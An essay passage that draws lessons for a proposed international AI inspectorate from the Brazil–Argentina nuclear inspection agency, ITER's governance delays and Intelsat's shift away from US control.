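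Sharing control between rivals is the best-supported approach, provided that both want the arrangement to work. Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, and the top post alternates between the two countries every year. Neither can easily use the agency against the other, and it still operates. But the two governments had become friendlier before they created it, and neither had a weapon to give up.

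ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows how sharing control among rivals can slow a large project. Its members are the EU, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. *Lit review of some international organisations*, a forum post that compares voting rules, puts the EU's share of the votes at about 45 percent and the other members' at about 10 percent each, with unanimity required for many decisions. In 2005 Japan gave up its bid to host the reactor in return for European support for a Japanese head and 20 percent of the staff posts, while paying about a tenth of the cost. The deal kept everyone in, but the project fell years behind schedule, and an outside review in 2013 criticised its management and slow decisions. Delays make a fusion reactor more expensive, but an AI inspectorate that took years to agree on an inspection would be useless.

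Intelsat, an organization for communications satellites, is closer to a case where one state is ahead. In 1964 the United States could have built the system alone, and according to the same post it gave up some control for the good publicity of an international body. At first an American company managed the satellites and held most of the votes. New agreements in the 1970s capped any one member's votes at 40 percent and introduced international management. The other members had a few years to negotiate, and they won these changes partly because the Americans wanted them as customers. If an AI agency starts with two states in charge and a promise to admit more, the smaller states would do well to get the date and rules for admission into the first treaty, while the founders still need their signatures.
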